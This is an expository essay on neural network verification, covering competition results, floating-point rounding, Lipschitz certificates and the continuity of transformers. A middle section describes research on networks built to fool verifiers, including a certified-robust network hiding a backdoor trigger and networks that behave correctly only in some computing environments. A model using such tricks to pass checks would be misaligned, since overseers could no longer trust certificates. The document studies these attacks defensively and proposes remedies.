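Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Amir and colleagues cite from the work on Reluplex. Kinks are enough to encode any problem in logic. Suppose p, q and r are inputs that should be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Then

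ReLU(r − p − q)

is 1 if the statement "p or q or not r" is false, and 0 if it is true. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but p − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero only when p is 0 or 1, so adding such terms to a second output detects the others. Asking whether the network can make all these expressions zero at once is then the same as asking whether all the statements can be true together, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

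*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems built on this idea. Each is a network that encodes a random formula with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems correctly, so these formulas were evidently not the worst case.

Amir and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP. The hardness result can only apply when the number of bits is allowed to become enormous compared with the length of the problem's description. For an 8-bit network, the problem is in NP, because a counterexample is a short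 list of 8-bit numbers that we can check by running the network once.

### What interval bounds can and can't do

Interval bounds gave the worst answer in our example partly because of the network itself. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) prove that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any ε > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region are within ε of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

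The construction cuts the function f into thin horizontal slices. Suppose f takes values between 0 and 1 and each slice is 0.01 thick. A separate part of the network computes how much of each slice lies below the graph of f. On a box where f ranges from 0.42 to 0.45, interval bounds show that the slices well below 0.42 are full and those well above 0.45 are empty. Only a few slices are uncertain, so the total error is at most a few hundredths.

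Continuity is essential here. If f has a jump, a small enough box on either side of it has a minimum and maximum that are nearly equal. A ReLU network is continuous, so it has to pass through the values in between at the jump, and its bounds on some small boxes must be wrong.

The theorem doesn't establish that training can find such a network, and the construction is far too large to use. The theorem also guarantees only an approximation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows that for some simple piecewise linear functions of one input, no ReLU network that computes them has exact interval bounds. The triangle relaxation can be exact for more functions of one input, but for some functions of several inputs, even convex ones, no ReLU network makes it exact. A verifier that relaxes neurons one at a time therefore needs splitting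 to be complete.

Engineers can train networks so that interval bounds work better on them. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained partly in this way and checked with α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-10, one network was 84% accurate, and the verifier proved that 66% of test images kept their correct label when every colour value could change by up to 2 of 255 steps. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network trained for that purpose was 57% accurate, and the verifier proved the same for 35% of images. Even these networks were hard to verify exactly. For a wider version of the first one, the verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 14% of images.

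### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition, held since 2020, that tests verifiers on a shared set of problems. A tool earns 10 points for each claim that it correctly proves or refutes, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The main track of 2026 had 3,373 claims. The 2025 figures below come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2025 and 2026 problems differed, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

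| Verifier | Proved, 2025 | Refuted, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

("Wrong" includes counterexamples that were missing or invalid.)

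α,β-CROWN won in both years, and in 2026 it settled 94% of the claims. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools have converged on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, running on graphics processors. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, combines several of the methods above. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Verifiers have improved considerably on ReLU networks. One benchmark consists of 186 claims about 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. When researchers first posed these claims, verification took days for some and never finished for others. In 2026, three tools settled all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per claim. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 claims about a photo classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of them allow only a single pixel to change.

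These scores may be wrong, because most of the claims have no independently known answer. In 2025, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 claims about CIFAR-100 images, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29 of the same 200. The two tools therefore contradicted each other on at least 19 claims, yet neither lost points under the main scoring rule. When the organisers allowed a tiny tolerance for rounding in the counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. In 2026, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT kept its points. But the designers of that problem set had removed every image for which they found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

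Only one set of problems in the main track of 2026 uses networks with sign activations. These networks are three binarised traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the problems, describes them as harder than the other image problems of that year because they combine many parameters, large inputs and no sparsity. No tool proved any of the 45 claims. α,β-CROWN refuted 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, and no other tool proved or refuted any.

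This is weak evidence that verifiers can't handle jumps. At least 36 of the claims were false, so at most nine could have been proved. The large differences in the number of counterexamples may reflect how well each tool's attacks work when gradients are zero. Few research groups work on binarised networks, and the leading tools get most of their speed from relaxations that suit kinks. Jia and Rinard's results suggest that a specialised solver could do better, but their networks, unlike the traffic-sign ones, were trained to be easy to verify.

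## Does a proof about the ideal network hold for the deployed one?

A proof about the ideal network does not always hold for the deployed one. The proofs so far concern the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network is a program that rounds the result of almost every operation, so its scores differ slightly from the ideal ones. This difference rarely matters for an input with a large score margin. But a proof covers every input in a set, including any with a tiny margin. Someone who chooses the weights can also make the rounding errors large.

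### Floating-point numbers

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number's leading digits and the position of its point separately, as scientific notation does. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes single precision as the de facto standard of the common machine-learning libraries. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, while double precision keeps 53 binary digits and half precision keeps 11.

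The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers widen as the numbers get larger in magnitude. In single precision, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. From 2²⁴ (16,777,216) to twice that, they are 2 apart, so the format can't represent the odd numbers in that range. When an exact result falls in a gap, the computer normally rounds it to the nearest available number. If two are equally near, it picks the one whose last binary digit is 0.

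### Why continuity on a computer is trivial

A single-precision number takes up 32 bits, so an input of 784 such numbers has at most 2^25,088 possible values. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the deployed network is equivalent to a finite table with at most that many entries.

Every function on a finite set of inputs is continuous. Each input has a nearest neighbour in the set, some distance away. If we choose a δ smaller than that distance, the only input within δ is the input itself, so the output doesn't change at all. This argument works equally well for a table filled with random labels, so knowing that the deployed network is continuous tells us nothing about it. (It also explains how a program can be continuous and still use more than one label. Its inputs don't form a connected space.)

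### Why rounding ruins the Lipschitz constant

For the ideal network, a Lipschitz constant tells us much more than continuity does. For the deployed one, it is useless. Take the small network

ReLU(x + 1) − 1,

which equals x whenever x is above −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In single precision, the computer has to round x + 1. At x = 2⁻²⁴, the exact sum lies halfway between 1 and the next available number, 1 + 2⁻²³. The tie goes to 1, and the output is 0. The next representable input is larger by only 2⁻⁴⁷, but that is enough to push the sum past the halfway point, and the output becomes 2⁻²³. The output has moved about 17 million times as far as the input.

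Because the table is finite, it has a largest ratio of output change to input change, which we could call its Lipschitz constant. But rounding can push two outputs a whole step apart even when their inputs are as close together as the format allows, so a certificate based on this constant would be at least 17 million times smaller than the ideal network's. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) therefore doesn't treat the deployed network as a Lipschitz function.

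As with quantised activations, a better bound adds a constant for rounding to the ideal network's bound. In this example, for inputs between 0 and 1, two outputs differ by at most the distance between the inputs plus 2⁻²³. The rounding term does not shrink as the inputs get closer.

### The order of addition

On paper, the order in which we add numbers doesn't matter. In single precision, it does. Working from left to right,

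2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0,

because 2²⁴ + 1 is one of the odd numbers that the format skips, and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. If we subtract first, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Double precision gives 1 both ways.

A neuron often adds hundreds or thousands of terms, and a graphics processor splits the additions among many units running in parallel. Cordeiro and colleagues list further reasons the same network can give different results on different systems. A library may compute the same layer with an explicit loop, as a matrix product or through a Fourier transform, depending on their predicted speed. It may also merge two layers into one. Mathematical libraries differ in how they round functions such as the exponential. ONNX, the standard file format that verifiers read, doesn't specify the order of operations, so the file alone doesn't determine the network's exact output.

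Engineers can force a system to repeat its calculations exactly, but this slows the system and takes considerable work, as *TAO* (2025) notes. The paper proposes a way to check a network's results within a tolerance.

In an ordinary network, these differences usually affect only the last few digits of a score. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy between platforms, but that came from repeating a whole training run, where small differences can build up over many steps. It doesn't measure what happens when a trained network classifies one image.

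### Sound for which network?

A verifier is sound for the ideal network if every property it proves is true of the function on real numbers. It is sound for the deployed network if every property it proves is true of every output the program can produce from any representable input in the set.

Rounding can cause errors in both the verifier's calculations and the network's. A verifier that works entirely in exact fractions makes no rounding errors, but its proof is still about the ideal network. Szász and colleagues stress this because people often assume that exact arithmetic solves the problem, which it does only if the deployed network uses exact arithmetic too.

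Counterexamples don't always carry over either. If the ideal margin at some input is a tiny negative number, rounding may make it positive on the machine. Cordeiro and colleagues report that on some VNN-COMP problems, an input that violated the property in the ideal network did not violate it in the floating-point program.

### Rounding inside the verifier

The standard remedy for the verifier's own errors is outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval may be slightly too wide, but it always contains the exact value.

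Many verifiers don't do this, partly because it is slow. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) tested several of them on nine of the 2025 competition's networks that encode logical formulas. They allowed five minutes for each problem and turned off the attacks that most verifiers run first, so that the verifiers had to rely on their proof methods.

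On an ordinary processor, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for two problems that have counterexamples. On a graphics processor, it did so for one. PyRAT rounds outward on an ordinary processor, where it gave no wrong answers but settled only one of the nine problems. Its version for graphics processors, which can't control the rounding, reported two false proofs. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds outward on both types of processor. It gave no wrong answers and settled two problems.

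α,β-CROWN had answered every problem of this type correctly in the competition, where its attacks were switched on. An attack prevents a false proof if it finds a counterexample first, but it can't do so when the counterexample is hard to find. Tsao and Talbot plausibly attribute the errors to rounding, but nine problems are very few, and the test doesn't rule out ordinary programming mistakes.

### What interval bounds guarantee

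Szász and colleagues ask whether outward rounding also makes a verifier sound for the deployed network. They study the simplest case, a sum of known numbers, because every neuron computes one.

The outward-rounded interval provably contains the exact sum. It also contains the sum the deployed network computes if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and precision as the machine running the network. If the machine may add them in any order, the interval misses a possible result for some sums.

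The earlier example shows how this happens. Suppose the verifier calculates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right in single precision. Every step is exact, so the verifier's interval contains only 1. If the machine calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ instead, it gets 0, which lies outside the interval.

If the verifier follows the machine's order, it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴ for the lower bound and up to 2²⁴ + 2 for the upper bound. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the machine's answer and the exact one.

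Linear bound propagation has the same weakness, since it reduces to interval arithmetic for a sum of known numbers. Szász and colleagues also considered searching for the order of addition that gives the lowest result, which would make the lower bound hold for every order. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find that order, and they suspect the search is NP-hard.

I think this makes the problem look harder than it is. A sound verifier doesn't need the lowest possible result, only some number that is certainly below it. A classical bound says that adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most about

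(n − 1)·u·(sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the three numbers in the example, this is about 4, so the deployed sum lies somewhere between about −3 and 5. That is a wide range, but it covers every order and takes no search. Murray's remedy, described below, uses a bound of this type.

### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed early on that these gaps matter. For a network that a complete verifier had certified as robust around certain inputs, they searched for nearby inputs that the running program labelled differently. Murray explains that their method looks for images whose distance from the decision boundary is almost exactly the permitted change, so that a tiny error determines the answer. Jia and Rinard also built networks that made an incomplete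 verifier give wrong results.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues went further and hid a backdoor in a network. A complete verifier certified the network as robust, although a trigger in the input changed the network's outputs. According to Szász and colleagues, the attack exploited numerical errors in the verifier's optimiser, so verifiers based only on bound propagation were not vulnerable to it.

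Szász and colleagues then showed that a network can behave normally in one computing environment and misbehave in another with the same weights and inputs. They modified an MNIST classifier that had been trained to resist attacks. The modified networks were 98.11% accurate in some environments and 0.11% accurate in others. One of them switched between these accuracies when only the number of images processed at once changed, on the same graphics processor.

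They ran eight verifiers on these networks, some in more than one configuration, for ten set-ups in total. They tested each set-up on 100 images and passed it if it never reported that the network was robust.

| What the hidden behaviour depended on | Set-ups that passed | Did it appear in an environment they ran? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 | yes |
| Order of addition, easy version | 10 of 10 | yes |
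| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 | yes |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 | no |

The verifiers included MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming; β-CROWN with branch and bound; and DeepPoly and DeepZ, whose developers had claimed they were sound under floating-point arithmetic. DeepPoly and DeepZ passed the harder order test, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since the theory behind these two verifiers doesn't guarantee it.

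The last row is the least worrying in practice, because the misbehaviour didn't appear in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure, because no one can know which orders a future machine will use. They require a proof to cover every environment in which someone might run the network.

Murray, however, lists DeepPoly and DeepZ among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A proof about double-precision execution doesn't cover single precision, so a tool can fail the precision test without contradicting that proof. But both tools also failed the hardest order test, which doesn't involve changing precision, so I would not rely on them to cover every order of addition.

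### False Lipschitz certificates

These attacks left open whether rounding could also defeat Lipschitz certificates, which guarantee a label when the margin m is greater than L·ε. The Lipschitz constant L is usually an overestimate, so these certificates are conservative, perhaps by enough to absorb the rounding errors.

Murray tested this on a certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray published in 2025. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and a computer has checked the proof that it is sound for the ideal network. Any false certificate must therefore come from rounding in the network itself.

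The first search started from a test image and moved it across the decision boundary. It then closed in on the boundary from both sides until it found two extremely close points that the deployed network labelled differently, even though the certifier guaranteed that they had the same label. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each of three networks (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). He ran the same networks in three formats and checked every pair in exact arithmetic.

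| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| Half precision | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single precision | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double precision | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

So the caution built into the certificates does not make them sound. The single-precision radii are tiny, though. Changing one pixel by one brightness step moves an image by about 0.004, which is 2,000 times the largest of these radii.

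The second search looked for failures that would matter to a user of the certifier. It started from test images certified at the radii normally used for these networks (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). For each one, it used projected gradient descent to look for another ordinary 8-bit image within the radius that the deployed network labelled differently. It found no such image for any of the three networks.

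A failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists, but there is good reason to expect the search to fail. Every certified image passes the test with some slack, the amount by which m exceeds L·ε, and L·ε usually overestimates how far the ideal margin can fall. A false certificate requires the rounding errors at the two images to exceed the slack plus this overestimate. For most test images in the ordinary networks, the rounding errors were far too small for that.

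### When someone else chooses the weights

The certificate includes no check that the rounding errors are small. Murray therefore altered the parameters of the three networks so that large numbers cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in practice. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same and the ideal margins hardly changed, but the rounding errors became about a million times larger.

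The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, the second search now found an ordinary image that was within the radius but got a different label from the deployed network. The search refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. These are minimum counts, since the search may have missed some.

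Using a larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't reliably fix this, because the rounding error doesn't shrink as the images get closer together. A certifier that examines only the ideal network can't distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones.

### Adding rounding error to the certificate

Murray's remedy keeps the ideal network's Lipschitz constant and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let E₀ be the most rounding can change the margin at the original image, and E₁ the most it can change the margin at any image within ε of the original. We can then get from the deployed network's margin at the original image to its margin at a changed image in three steps.

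1. The ideal margin at the original image is at least the deployed margin there minus E₀.
2. The ideal margin at the changed image is lower by at most L·ε.
3. The deployed margin at the changed image is lower than the ideal margin there by at most E₁.

The label is therefore safe if the deployed margin at the original image is greater than

L·ε + E₀ + E₁.

With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 20, the ordinary certificate gives a radius of 0.1. If E₀ and E₁ are both 0.05, the new certificate gives 0.095.

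Murray calculates the allowances by working forward through the layers. Each weighted sum of n terms has an error of at most about n·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For 784 inputs in single precision, n·u is about 0.00005. The next layer can amplify this error as much as any other change in its input, and it adds rounding errors of its own. The certifier also has to check that no number becomes too large for the format, because the error formula fails if one does.

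Large intermediate values produce large allowances, so this method detects the problem in the altered networks. It certified none of their test images at the usual radii and rejected every false certificate that the first search had found.

### What the correction costs

The stricter test certifies fewer images. The table gives certified accuracy for six single-precision networks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains particle physics measurements.

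| Test set | Ideal network | Deployed, worst-case allowance | Deployed, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The last column uses a second run of the network in double precision. Double-precision errors are so small that the difference between the two runs is almost exactly the single-precision error at that image. The second run also gives the actual sizes of the intermediate values, which are often much smaller than the worst case.

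CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images are large relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the Euclidean length of the input, while L·ε grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a typical length of about 29, which is 207 times the radius of 0.141. For EMNIST, the ratio is 35. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case allowance for rounding was on average slightly larger than L·ε, so it more than doubled the margin that a typical image needed. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point.

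In double precision, every certificate for the ideal network still holds after the correction for rounding error. In half precision, the certifier can't certify anything, because the unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹. With n = 3,072 inputs, n·u is 1.5, so the possible rounding error is larger than the numbers being computed.

Murray's method checks an image in 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray compared it with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's certified accuracy fell from 41.3% to 3.0% when it accounted for single-precision rounding, even though Murray's modified version underestimated the errors. GPUPoly makes an allowance for each product inside its analysis, and these allowances compound from layer to layer, whereas Murray's method makes a single allowance in the final margin.

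So far, the method works only for fairly small, fully connected ReLU networks. It assumes that the machine follows the standard rounding rules, which merged operations and specialised chips may not follow. Even TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, so Murray had to run the networks another way, though an appendix extends the theory to this case. A computer has checked the main theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

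### How large is the risk?

I think the risk is small for an honestly trained network in single precision. Murray's false certificates for such networks are for points almost exactly on the decision boundary. They cover changes of around one millionth, which are too small for an image file to record, so nobody would rely on them in practice.

Proofs from complete verifiers are more vulnerable to rounding error because they have no built-in slack. If the lowest ideal margin in the permitted region is barely above zero, the verifier correctly reports a proof, but rounding can still flip the deployed network's label. A simple precaution is to require the margin to exceed a bound on the rounding error, not just zero. The risk is greater at lower precision. In half precision, Murray found false certificates with radii of up to 0.009, more than twice the distance an image moves when one pixel changes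 by one brightness step.

The risk is real when someone else supplies the weights, for example when a company downloads a network or buys one from a contractor. An ordinary accuracy test on the deployment machine would expose the networks that Szász and colleagues built, because their accuracy collapses when the hidden behaviour appears. The test would miss Murray's altered networks, which remain accurate on unmodified images. For those, the user needs a bound on the rounding error.

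Murray cites a 2024 paper in which Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found that rounding can also make a calculated certified radius slightly larger than the true one, and that adversarial examples exist between the two. Randomized smoothing is vulnerable to this too, because a program has to calculate its radius. Its noise also comes from a finite list of numbers instead of a true bell curve, so the proof's assumptions hold only approximately. Rounding the final radius down by enough to cover all the errors in the calculation fixes the overestimate, but it doesn't fix the noise.

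### Fixed-point arithmetic

Another option is to replace floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of steps of a fixed size, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order doesn't matter. With 32-bit whole numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in any order.

Multiplication still needs rounding, because the product of two multiples of 1/256 is a multiple of 1/65,536, which the program has to round to the nearest 1/256. But the designer decides where this happens, and each rounding changes the result by at most 1/512. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to make verification sound for deployed networks, because the rounding error has a known limit.

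The verifier can then work on the deployed function itself, for example by treating its values as integer unknowns in an integer program. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this requires different methods from those in mainstream verifiers, which represent values as real numbers. Rounding also introduces jumps, which relaxations handle less well than kinks. Converting a floating-point network to fixed point produces a new function, so a proof about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the converted one.

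Engineers can also verify the floating-point program directly, by translating the network into ordinary code and giving it to a general software verifier. This accounts for the actual operations and their order, but it doesn't yet work well at scale. Murray describes a 2025 benchmark for this approach whose largest network has 170,000 parameters, and existing tools solve few of its problems.

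## Are large language models continuous?

Large language models are continuous in some stages but not in others. A model splits a text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its vector. A network then uses these vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The text and the choice of token are discrete, so only the step from vectors to probabilities can be continuous in the ordinary sense.

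Most language models are transformers. In a dense transformer, which uses all its weights on every token, the probabilities depend continuously on the vectors. In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token, the probabilities can jump.

### What counts as a small change to a text?

We can change an image slightly by making one pixel a little brighter, but a vocabulary contains nothing between "cat" and "dog". We therefore have to choose how to measure the distance between two texts before we can call a change to a text small.

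One way to measure the distance between two texts is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their tokens differ. Changing "do now open the valve" to "do not open the valve" gives a distance of one, although it reverses the meaning. Deleting a word near the start of a long text can give a distance in the hundreds, because every later token moves to a new position.

For texts of a fixed length, a language model is trivially continuous in this sense, as a program on a computer was, because the smallest possible change is one token.

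The other choice is the distance between token vectors. Someone who runs the model can enter vectors that belong to no token, though someone who only types text can't. The possible vectors fill a continuous space, so a model could be continuous or discontinuous on it.

### From token vectors to probabilities

In a transformer, tokens influence one another through attention. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a token with query q, the network gives token j the weight

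w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d).

Here k_j is that token's key, d is the number of entries in a key, and q·k_j is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is the weighted average of the values,

(w₁v₁ + … + w_nv_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n).

In models that generate text, the average covers only the token itself and those before it. An exponential is always positive, so the formula never divides by zero and the average is continuous.

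The other parts are mostly affine maps, continuous activations and additions. The final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A stack of continuous layers is continuous, by the same argument used for ReLU networks.

Layer normalisation needs more care. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by √(variance + ε). For the vector (a, −a), the first entry becomes

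a / √(a² + ε).

If ε is zero, this is 1 for every positive a and −1 for every negative a, so it jumps like a sign neuron. If ε is 0.00001, the function is continuous, with a slope of about 316 at a = 0. Real models normally include a positive ε, but some theoretical papers set it to zero, as Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*.

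### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Attention is continuous, but no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Suppose each vector is a single number, all three weight matrices are 1, and the text consists of the tokens 1,000, −1,000 and x. The output for x is a weighted average of the three tokens. At x = 0, all three attention weights are 1 before normalization, and the average is 0. At x = 0.001, the first two weights become e and 1/e, or about 2.72 and 0.37, and the average is about 575, so the output has moved about 575,000 times as far as the input.

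If we replace 1,000 with s, the slope at x = 0 is (2s² + 1)/3, which grows without limit as s increases. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) trace the problem to these unbounded dot products and credit the result to Kim and colleagues (2021).

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for each text length if its input vectors stay within a bounded region. Layer normalisation with a positive ε keeps them in such a region, so a transformer that normalises vectors before every attention step can have a finite constant, even though attention on unbounded inputs has none.

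That constant can depend on the length of the text. Suppose 10,000 tokens all give nearly all their attention to the first token. If the value of that token moves by 0.01, so do 10,000 outputs, and together they move a straight-line distance of 1. This is a hundredfold increase, the square root of the number of tokens. Castin and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in a bounded region, the constant grows at most in proportion to this square root. (In a bounded region the weights can't differ without limit, so one token can't keep nearly all the attention in an arbitrarily long text.)

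### Transformers trained with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, built the Lipschitz bound into the network. To measure a change to the input, they calculated the root mean square of the changes to the entries of each token's vector, then took the largest value across tokens.

Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and divided the dot products by d instead of √d. With a further scaling factor, this gives attention a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as long as the vectors have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. They also took a weighted average of each block's input and output. An ordinary transformer adds the two, which can double the Lipschitz constant even if the block's own constant is 1. Over 24 blocks, the constant could grow by a factor of 17 million. Finally, after every training step, they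 reduced any weight matrix that stretched vectors by more than a set limit.

A small transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted 60% of next tokens correctly on Shakespeare's works. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On internet text, bounding the Lipschitz constant of a 145-million-parameter transformer reduced performance much more.

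| Limit on each weight matrix | Proven Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate because, with a score margin of 2, it guarantees a radius of only about 10⁻²⁶⁴, far below the smallest positive number that single precision can store. The true constant is probably much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside this network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, so the network was far from the worst case that the bound allows.

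Even the bound of 10 does little to limit how much a change to the text itself can move the scores. In these networks, the vectors of two tokens can be up to 2 apart, so replacing one token could move the scores by as much as 20.

Furuya and colleagues show that limiting the Lipschitz constant need not rule out good functions. Their attention layer subtracts a small multiple of the attention average from the token's vector. With matching weight matrices, this is a step downhill on a convex (bowl-shaped) function, and a short enough step never moves two points further apart. The layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the token being updated, however long the surrounding text. They prove that, on a bounded region, transformers built from such layers can approximate every function with the same limit. Like the existence theorems for image classifiers, the proof doesn't provide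 a way to train such a model.

### Inputs between two words

The network accepts any vectors, so we can feed it points between two tokens. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) did this with "apples" and "bananas" in Llama 3 and several other models. When they asked whether the mixture was red, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no as they moved from apples to bananas. Llama 3 treated every mixture as a fruit. They also asked for the mixture's most common colour, and near the middle Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral answered green.

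Continuity guarantees that the probabilities change gradually, but not that the answers in between make sense, so the sensible answers are the more interesting finding. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models contain a fruit between apples and bananas whose colour is neither red nor yellow. A simpler possibility is that the models answer "green" where the evidence for red and yellow is weak, because both apples and unripe bananas can be green.

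They also varied how long a token lasts. In their extended version of attention, a token of duration one half gets half its usual weight in the average. They repeated "apple" four times, asked Llama 3 how many fruits the sentence mentioned, and gradually shortened the four tokens. The most likely answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 such counting tasks, the models gave nearly three times as many different answers as they would have if only the number of tokens mattered. Reducing the duration of whole sentences had a similar effect on a question about how many items Alice had bought.

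Marro and colleagues take this as evidence that language models interpret language differently from people, but the formula explains part of the result. If we ignore position, four identical tokens of duration one half contribute as much to the average as two full tokens, so "two" is a reasonable answer.

### When continuity limits a model

Pasten and colleagues study the opposite problem to steepness, where a model's output can't change enough when a few tokens change. Their theorem covers transformers whose token vectors and position codes (the numbers that encode each token's position) stay within a bounded region. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if two texts have the same length and the same last token and differ in at most a share δ of their positions, their next-token probabilities differ by at most ε.

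The same δ works for texts of every length, so this continuity is nontrivial, unlike continuity for texts of a fixed length. In a text of a million tokens, a δ of 0.001 allows a thousand changes.

The theorem holds because attention averages over tokens. When the vectors are bounded, the largest raw weight is at most some factor r times the smallest, so a share δ of the tokens gets at most about r·δ of the attention. If r is 100, a single token among 100,000 gets at most about 0.1%. The theorem requires the last token to match because its vector also reaches the output directly.

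The hard part of the proof is the start of the text. The second token can attend only to itself and the first, so changing the first may greatly change the second token's vector. Pasten and colleagues show that these large changes stay confined to a small share of positions, so most vectors, including the last, remain close to their original values from layer to layer.

Now suppose a model has learned to continue a long row of zeros, and always gives the next zero a lead of at least 0.2 in probability. Choose δ so that no probability can move by more than 0.05. In any long text that ends in 0 and differs from all zeros in at most a share δ of positions, zero still leads by at least 0.1. The model must therefore fail on

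1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000 1 …,

where the runs of zeros keep getting longer. By the hundredth 1, only 2% of the symbols are 1s, and the share keeps falling. Once it is small enough, the model predicts 0 every time a 1 is due.

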